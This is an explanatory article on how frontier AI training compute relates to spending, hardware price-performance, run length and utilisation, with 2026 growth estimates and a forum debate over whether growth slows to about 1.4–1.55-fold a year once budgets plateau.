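# Frontier AI training compute growth after spending stops rising

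## How training compute, spending and hardware prices fit together

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce one AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, meaning the largest ones at a given date. Part of that growth comes from chips that deliver more speed per dollar, but a larger part comes from developers buying more chips every year. Budgets cannot keep multiplying forever, so some forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow sharply once spending levels off. The accounting behind their forecast, which relates compute to money, is simple but easy to misapply because "spending" can mean at least four different amounts.

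Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. It is a total count, while chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Many chips do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that as two FLOP, as manufacturers' data sheets usually do. Operations count the same whatever the precision of the numbers, although chips do 16-bit operations much faster than 32-bit ones.

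### One training run, step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. It did not publish the hardware details, so the figures below come from secondhand reports and outside estimates. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) puts the system at about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with rumours and other estimates ranging from 20,000 to 25,000. Each A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

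1. Chips times speed per chip gives the peak speed of the system: 24,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
2. A run of 95 days lasts 8.2 million seconds. At peak speed throughout, the system would do 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Real runs fall well short of the peak. At 34% of it, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The percentage in the last step is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The 34% is the value that reconciles the reported chips and days with Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured it. It falls within the typical range, which slightly supports the estimate.

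The estimate of GPT-4's training compute ranges from 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the low end of every input (20,000 chips, 90 days, 30% utilization), to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the high end (25,000 chips, 100 days, 50% utilization). Epoch AI is more cautious and labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. That range has to cover every model in the category, so it is probably too wide for GPT-4 unless the secondhand reports are entirely wrong.

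### From one run to yearly growth

To bring money in, replace the number of chips with what they cost. Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculates it as a chip's peak speed divided by its price. Spending times price-performance then gives the peak speed of the system, and the rest of the calculation stays as it was:

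training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × run length × utilisation

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per second per dollar, by seconds and by a fraction gives a result in FLOP. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. At the peak speed above, that is about 9 billion FLOP per second per dollar. The A100 chip alone, at its 2020 price of about $15,000, offered about 21 billion. Servers and networking account for most of the difference, so a figure for bare chips should never be combined with a budget for whole systems in the formula.

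A faster chip also makes compute cheaper only if its speed rises more than its price. Nvidia's V100 of 2018 ran at 125 trillion FLOP per second and sold for $11,458, according to price records from Cottier and colleagues. The A100 of 2020 ran at 312 trillion, making it 2.5 times as fast but 1.3 times as expensive. Compute per dollar therefore grew 1.9 times in a little over two years, or about 1.35 times a year before adjusting for inflation. One pair of chips is weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI's estimate for a longer period is also 1.35 times a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47.

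The formula is a product, so the yearly growth factors of its terms multiply. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training system this year, and each dollar buys 10 billion FLOP per second, giving the system a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Next year the developer spends 2.4 times as much, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed. The new system's peak speed is 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and if run length and utilisation are unchanged, training compute also grows by a factor of 3.4. If the budget had stayed at $1 billion, compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.4.

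Long-range forecasts leave out run length and utilisation because both have ceilings. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 34% could at most triple its compute by raising utilisation. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose only about 1.1 times a year among the 22 frontier models with data. Run length has contributed much more, growing about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, only spending and price-performance can keep growing year after year.

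The formula is true by definition, so it does not show how a change in one factor might affect the others. If developers stop raising their budgets, for example, chip sellers may have to accept lower profit margins, and price-performance would improve faster for a while. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* prefers to split the same total into physical quantities: speed per square millimetre of chip, chip area produced worldwide, the share of chips that one run uses, and time. Both versions must give the same answer for any past year, but their forecasts can differ because holding budgets fixed is a different assumption from holding factory output fixed.

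### Comparing growth rates

A quantity that grows 3.4-fold a year takes 1.9 years to rise tenfold, while one that grows 1.4-fold a year takes 6.8 years, or 3.6 times as long. The ratio of the two annual multipliers is only about 2.4, so it understates the difference.

The right way to compare growth factors is by their logarithms, which add when the factors multiply. The base-10 logarithms of 2.4 and 1.4 are 0.38 and 0.15, which add up to 0.53, the logarithm of 3.4. Researchers call the logarithm of a yearly growth factor its orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Dividing 1 by this number gives the years needed for a tenfold increase.

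| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.11 | 32 months | 8.8 years |
| 1.4× | 0.15 | 25 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.4× | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 3.4× | 0.53 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5 months | 1.4 years |

When growth is slow, small differences in the rate matter a good deal. A tenfold increase takes about three years longer if price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year rather than 1.5.

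Logarithms can also be used to calculate each factor's share of the growth. In the round-number example, spending accounts for 0.38 of the 0.53, or 72%. Epoch AI applied the same method to 63 frontier models from 2018 onwards, using chips in place of dollars. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and run length by 1.53. The number of chips therefore accounts for about 40% of the growth and run length for about a third. Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend is based on a different set of models.

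### Four amounts that all go by the name of spending

The spending in the formula is the *purchase cost* of a training system. Cottier and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the price of a chip by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server (their figure for the A100) and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. They leave out the building and its power supply, which current prices usually include. For example, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front. The largest one in operation in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had 1,037 megawatts of power by Epoch AI's estimate.

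The *amortised cost* of a run is much smaller, because the hardware is still there when the run ends. Cottier and colleagues charge a run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. They assume that chips lose value at the pace at which new hardware improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which takes 28% off the value in the first year. For short runs this gives a simple formula:

amortised cost = value of the hardware at the start × run length in years × 0.32

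Under the paper's dating rules, GPT-4's chips had been available for about 21 months when the training run began, and their value had dropped from $800 million to roughly $460 million. The 95-day run used up 8.4% of that remaining value, or $38 million. Adding electricity brings the total close to the $40 million the paper reports, which is a twentieth of the chips' purchase cost.

This cost estimate depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's 2023 study wrote hardware off evenly over two years, which would charge the same run 13% of the purchase price, about $100 million. Cloud rental prices give costs about twice as high on average as the method of Cottier and colleagues. They claim accuracy only within a factor of three or four for a single run. Growth rates are more reliable because an error that stays constant from year to year cancels out. Across 41 frontier models, the amortised cost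 grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the purchase cost grew 2.5 times a year.

Mixing the two amounts greatly overstates the growth in spending. Comparing GPT-4's $40 million with a $38 billion data centre of 2026 makes spending appear to have risen 950-fold in about four years, or 5.6 times a year. Using purchase cost for both gives a 48-fold rise, or 2.6 times a year, and even that is somewhat high because the later figure includes the building.

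A subtler mistake is to count run length twice. Doubling the length of a run doubles its amortised cost, so growth in amortised cost already includes the effect of longer runs, and multiplying it by growth in run length counts that effect again. Growth in purchase cost does not include it. The familiar product of 2.4 and 1.4 is therefore growth in total compute if 2.4 is growth in amortised cost, and growth in the speed of training systems if 2.4 is growth in purchase cost.

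A developer's *yearly compute bill* covers far more than final training runs. OpenAI rented nearly all its computing power in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the bill was about $5 billion for research and training plus $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). The final training run for GPT-4.5, the largest model in that period, cost about $400 million, or 8% of the research and training bill, based on middling values from Epoch AI's ranges (70,000 H100 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour). Most of the rest went on experiments, other models and training runs that led to no release. Bills have since grown, and Anthropic's came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. A developer could hold its bill flat and still train a much larger model by moving chips from experiments or from serving customers.

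*Industry capital expenditure* is the largest amount and the one most often in the news. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars* gives a higher total for 2025, partly because it includes Oracle and new finance leases, which are long rentals similar to buying on credit. Some of the money pays for data centre leases, power contracts and upkeep of older systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

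Capital expenditure also differs from the other amounts in its timing. Companies pay for chips up front and use them for years, so the stock of working chips grows even when yearly spending is flat, as long as purchases exceed retirements. Developers could then keep building larger training systems for a time by taking a bigger share of that stock. For training compute, the spending plateau therefore begins only when inflation-adjusted spending on the largest training systems stops rising, not when the industry's total capital expenditure levels off.

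## What is growing in 2026: training runs, laboratory compute and world chip sales

Published growth rates for AI compute in late 2026, most of them from Epoch AI, range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year. They describe different quantities, and only the fivefold figure is for training compute.

| Quantity | Growth per year | What Epoch AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5×, since 2020 | Operations used to train one language model |
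| OpenAI's total compute | About 4×, in 2024 and 2025 | All chips the company uses, inferred from their power supply |
| World stock of AI chips | 2.6×, in the latest year | All AI chips sold to date, by peak speed |
| Quarterly chip sales | 2.5×, since 2024 | AI chips sold in three months, by peak speed |
| Developers' compute spending | 4× for Anthropic, 3× for OpenAI | Dollars paid for all uses of compute |

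### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the trend in training compute among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and is growing four- to sixfold a year (90% interval). Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing 5, the midpoint of the range for compute growth, by 3.5 shows that compute per dollar is rising about 1.4-fold a year. By the logarithmic method, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute.

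Evidence for the most recent part of the trend is thin because the leading developers have stopped publishing how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) states in a note that data on closed models, whose inner workings are private, is limited after early 2025. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and fivefold annual growth from then would put the largest run at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

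The hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre by computing speed, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the whole site could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 100 days. No public estimate shows that anyone has completed such a run.

A long-run average also responds slowly to a change in growth. Suppose the largest runs grew fivefold a year for five years and then 2.5-fold a year for two. Average growth over the seven years would be 4.1-fold a year, still inside Epoch AI's interval. The fivefold rate is therefore good evidence about growth up to 2024 but weak evidence about growth in 2026.

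### The total compute of each developer

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures cover all the company's work, including experiments and answering users' questions.

Power tripled each year, but computing speed grew faster because newer chips do more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the gigawatts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The conversion uses Nvidia's chip and server specifications, plus assumptions about which chips OpenAI used each year. The result is 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years.

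We can check this estimate against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which media reports put at $16 billion in 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, that pays for about 910,000 H100s running all year. A fleet growing at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million would average about 900,000, so the two methods agree well, though the hourly price is a rough figure.

For the other developers, Epoch AI has to combine scattered power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Its estimates have wide ranges, especially for laboratories that share chips with a parent company.

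| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The size of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic depends partly on which chips are counted. Both companies sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the chips used to run the models for those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows the companies' own accounting, which leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25% and widen its lead.

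A company's total compute is also a poor guide to how much is available for training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, research and training accounted for about 73% of its compute spending, according to the press-based estimates in the previous section. If those shares also held for the chips in use at the end of each year, OpenAI's research compute tripled during 2025 while its total grew 4.5-fold. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, so compute for the final training runs could have grown at a different rate.

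OpenAI's plans imply somewhat slower growth. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power supply will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold.

### Chip sales and the world stock

Epoch AI bases its worldwide figures on chip sales, which it estimates from financial reports and company disclosures. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, it adds different makes of chip together by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Nvidia's older A100s counts as about a third of an H100. The quality of the data varies by manufacturer. In *AI chip production*, Epoch AI gives a range of 356,000 to 501,000 chips for H100 sales in the last quarter of 2023, but it labels some early figures for Amazon's chips "more speculative" and warns against reading the ranges for Huawei's too literally.

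The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By Epoch AI's figures, chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power requires chip spending to rise only about 1.7-fold a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure at that rate, 70% a year.

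Growth in a single quarter can differ greatly from the trend. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, growth of 2.5-fold a year is only 26% a quarter.

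The world stock, which is the running total of these sales, had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of it was in operation yet. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two, about 12 million.

The stock of chips can grow at a different rate from chip sales for years. When sales surged in 2023, few chips were already in place, so the stock grew very quickly. As chips accumulate, each quarter's sales add a smaller share to the total, and the stock's growth rate approaches that of sales. Epoch AI's estimates fit this pattern, with the stock growing about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the latest year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock should soon grow at the same rate.

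The growth rate here also depends on the unit. A second Epoch AI index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which both affect how fast a chip can run a finished model. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure measures growth in training runs.

### What developers pay for compute

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 total.

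Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown much faster than its long-run rate. Its bill reportedly more than tripled in half a year, reaching around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. Its spending in 2026 probably grew faster than the compute it received, because prices also rose. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium.

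### Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its runs

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a rare direct indication of how large recent training runs have been. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

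Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a model reach a given ability with less training compute. Kaplan thinks this progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because experiments need so much of it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. California and New York both use that number in law to decide which models count as frontier models.

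The statement doesn't refute Epoch AI's trend, because Epoch AI tracks the largest models and Kaplan was writing about models among the most capable, which can be different ones. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, although it was weaker after its initial training on text, and it had far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A Claude model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, and Grok 4 may still lie on Epoch AI's trend.

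Kaplan's remark about public estimates raises a more serious problem. When training compute is undisclosed, anyone who assumes that a very capable new model must also be very large will find continued growth whether or not it happened. There was an earlier sign of this problem in March 2025, when Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement, which added that future models would be much bigger.

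### How the disclosure changed one forecaster's estimates

The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the initial training on text. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, replied in the same thread that "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below that threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

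This still forced Nesov to revise an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models. The arithmetic uses a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token, a short piece of text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reconcile the smaller model with Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov also had to assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed.

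Nesov's estimate of operations fell by a factor of four, but the estimate of hardware only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The other factor of two arises because Nesov now assumes that the training run used 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does half as fast as the 8-bit arithmetic assumed before. The cost of a run depends on the chips, so it can change much less than the FLOP count.

Nesov also lowered the estimate for Anthropic's next large model, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. The new figure is less than a third of what Epoch AI's trend implies for the end of 2026, but five times Nesov's rough figure for Fable 5.0. If these guesses are right, Anthropic's largest runs are smaller than forecasters expected but still growing quickly. All of this is inferred from prices and a single sentence about "most" models.

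### Budgets and run sizes can part ways

At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A run ten times as large would have cost a seventh of that quarter's spending, so lack of money was not why Anthropic kept most of its models below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Because any one run takes such a small share of the budget, spending on it can easily grow at a different rate from the budget. Suppose a developer's yearly budget rises from $10 billion to $40 billion while the share for its largest run falls from 5% to 2%. The budget has quadrupled, but spending on the largest run has grown only 1.6-fold, from $500 million to $800 million. If the budget then stays at $40 billion the next year and the share returns to 5%, spending on the largest run rises 2.5-fold, to $2 billion.

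Run sizes can also stall for reasons unrelated to money. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Compute bills alone would not reveal such a pause, and an observer who tracked only the largest runs could mistake it for a spending plateau. Telling the two apart requires data on how developers divide their compute, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as one of three measures for public reporting.

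## The argument that growth will slow when spending stops rising

The case for a slowdown has four premises:

1. Training compute grows mainly because developers spend more on each new training system.
2. Spending cannot keep multiplying for long.
3. Once spending stops rising, only better hardware per dollar can make training runs larger.
4. Hardware per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year.

Together they imply that training compute will eventually grow about 1.4-fold a year. Premise 1 affects only how much growth slows. If spending had contributed little to past growth, compute would grow almost as fast after spending levelled off.

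In the spring of 2025, Vladimir Nesov quantified this argument in *Slowdown After 2028*. One reply gave a competing calculation, and the exchange that followed led Nesov to revise the result.

### Nesov's calculation

Nesov takes the costs of three training systems built two years apart and extends the trend to 2028 and 2030. These costs cover whole systems, not just chips.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
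|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's: 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5's and Grok 3's: about 100,000 H100 chips each | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4 to 5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Abilene site: 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 to 28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | not given | $770 billion |

1. From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the largest systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.
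2. From 2024 to 2026 their cost rises about 5.5-fold, or 2.35-fold a year.
3. At that pace a system costs $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone could pay the second sum unless AI had become far more capable by then.
4. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's. In three and a half months at 40% utilisation, it could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
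5. If budgets then stay at $140 billion, speed grows only 1.4-fold a year. A second 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050, while the first took six.

In orders of magnitude, growth falls from 0.55 a year to 0.15, which Nesov describes as a 3.7-fold slowdown.

The 1.4 is Epoch AI's long-run trend, rounded up from 1.39, and Nesov checked it against two of the systems in the table. An H100 system cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A Blackwell system costs about $55,000 for 2.5 times that speed, or $22,000 for the same speed. The price roughly halved in two years, so compute per dollar grew 1.42-fold a year.

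Nesov's hardware forecast for 2026 has held up well. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, somewhat more than Nesov expected of Abilene. Nesov also calculated that a 2026 system could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic used far less for most of its models that year. The calculation gives the largest run that the hardware allows, and developers may choose to stay well below it.

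### How much the rough numbers matter

Annual growth in speed should equal growth in cost multiplied by growth in price-performance. Nesov's figures for cost (2.35) and price-performance (1.42) multiply to 3.34, but the reported growth in speed is 3.55. The two results differ because Nesov measured speed from 2022 to 2026 but cost only from 2024 to 2026. Speed rose 14-fold between 2022 and 2024 (3.7-fold a year) and 11-fold between 2024 and 2026 (3.3-fold a year), so the figures agree for the later period.

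The mismatch barely changes the result. With growth of 3.34-fold a year after 2026, the 2028 system would be about 1,700 times as fast as GPT-4's, and repeating that increase at 1.4-fold a year would take 22.1 years instead of 22.6. The growth in speed between 2024 and 2026 also supports premise 1, since spending accounts for 71% of it by the logarithmic method.

An error in the estimate that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year would matter far more. A second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years if hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and 29 years if it improves 1.3-fold, so the increase could be complete anywhere from 2047 to 2057.

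### A rival calculation based on chip supply

The split into physical quantities mentioned in the first section comes from the forum user romeo, one of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario, who objected that a formula based on money depends on things like chip designers' profit margins. Written out, it is:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced worldwide × share of chips in one run × run length

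romeo expected the first three factors to grow 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year for the three years from 2025. Their product is about 3.3, which romeo rounded to 3.4, so the two methods give similar growth rates for the boom.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, gives the same three rates and explains where they come from. The rate for speed per unit of area follows Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans for its Rubin chip, which he expected to be six times as fast as an H100 on 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold improvement in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

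Dean expected two supply bottlenecks to limit the growth in chip area: advanced packaging, which connects processors closely to their memory, and the fast memory itself. Capacity for each could double every year, but newer designs are harder to make, which reduces the growth by a factor of 1.2, to about 1.65-fold a year. Silicon wafers were plentiful by comparison. AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, and even if output doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

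The factor of 1.5 comes from the largest developers taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. In early 2025 Dean expected the share held by each of the top two or three to rise from 5–10% to 15–20% by the end of 2027. OpenAI was on that path in 2025, when its compute grew 4.5-fold and the world stock grew threefold, raising its share 1.5-fold. However, these shares cover all of a developer's work, while romeo's formula requires the share used for one training run. The two grow at the same rate only if the largest run uses a constant fraction of the developer's chips, and Dean expected the fraction used for training runs to shrink.

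Developers cannot keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips indefinitely. The five developers listed in the previous section had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 31% of all AI chips sold by then. If each developer's share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, their combined share would exceed 100% before the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, growth at the top laboratories will depend much more directly on world chip production once their share can no longer rise. To sustain the laboratories' current growth, the whole industry would have to expand faster, although its capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

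romeo therefore assumed that the share would stop growing in the long run. Chip output would grow 1.3-fold a year, because manufacturers would have used up their spare capacity and have to build new factories. Speed per unit of area would grow 1.2-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 1.56-fold a year, a 2.8-fold slowdown. romeo was not sure of the rates and thought both could easily be 1.2, which would give 1.44-fold growth and almost remove the disagreement with Nesov.

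Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a newer projection of chip supply, puts growth in the world's AI compute at 3.4-fold a year in the past, about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main obstacle is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. At these rates, the compute of a developer with a constant share of the world's chips would grow more slowly than even Nesov's original calculation implies. However, the forecast gives some of its totals in gigawatts. If its growth rates also refer to power, gains in speed per watt would make compute grow faster than those rates.

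### How the two sides reached about 1.55

romeo first suspected that Nesov had overestimated the slowdown by assuming that chip sellers would keep their profit margins when demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing all avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years. The larger revision came from Nesov's other assumption, that spending would stay flat for two decades.

Nesov used the dot-com boom as a guide. The largest capital projects of around 2000, by the telecommunications companies Global Crossing and Level 3 Communications, cost $19 to 26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest cloud companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI follows the same course, the largest companies in 2050 will spend $420 billion a year, three times $140 billion. Nesov also assumed that one training system could absorb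 two years of that spending, since Nvidia brings out a major new generation of hardware about every two years. A training system in 2050 would then cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure of $140 billion.

A sixfold rise over 22 years is a little under 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 for better hardware gives growth of about 1.55-fold a year, and romeo agreed that this matched the supply-side result. Both accepted that growth would slow threefold and that the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive by about 2045.

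| Calculation | Yearly growth factors | Total growth per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, original | Spending 1.0, price-performance 1.4 | 1.40× | 22.6 |
| romeo, low case | Chip output 1.2, speed per area 1.2 | 1.44× | 20.8 |
| Nesov, revised | Spending 1.1, price-performance 1.4 | 1.54× | 17.6 |
| romeo, central case | Chip output 1.3, speed per area 1.2 | 1.56× | 17.1 |

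The dot-com comparison is loose, but the result does not depend much on it. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, twice the figure that Nesov used. Doubling the 2050 budget to match would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than two years.

A more serious problem is that the two calculations agree on the total but not on its parts. In romeo's calculation, the chip area in the largest system grows 1.3-fold a year, while in Nesov's the system's budget grows only 1.1-fold. Both can be true only if each dollar buys about 18% more chip area every year, which would make chip area 17 times cheaper after 17 years. But Nesov wrote in the same discussion that the cost per unit of area probably would not fall, because wafers are getting more complicated to make. romeo later guessed that area per dollar would grow about 1.1-fold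 a year, or about fivefold over the same period. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for 1.55, and the whole range from 1.4 to 1.56 remains reasonable on these assumptions.

The revised rate assumes that inflation-adjusted spending keeps rising by nearly a tenth each year. If that spending stays flat, Nesov's method still gives a rate of 1.4.

### What Nesov does not claim

Nesov predicts a slowdown only if AI fails to become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, because larger earnings could pay for larger systems. For the slowdown to last until 2045, reinforcement learning would also have to disappoint, with no other transformative advance before then. Nesov does not particularly expect all this but "can't confidently rule it out".

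If speed grew 1.4-fold a year, the largest system of 2038 would still be about 29 times as fast as that of 2028, which is very rapid growth by the standards of most industries. The forecast covers only hardware, so it does not estimate how much developers could gain from better training methods.

The smooth curve is also a simplification. Nesov expects that if demand failed around 2029 or 2030, many AI companies would go bankrupt or become irrelevant. Spending would fall in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower base. The 1.1-fold rate is an average over that period, and actual growth could be much lower for several years.

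### Which premise each objection attacks

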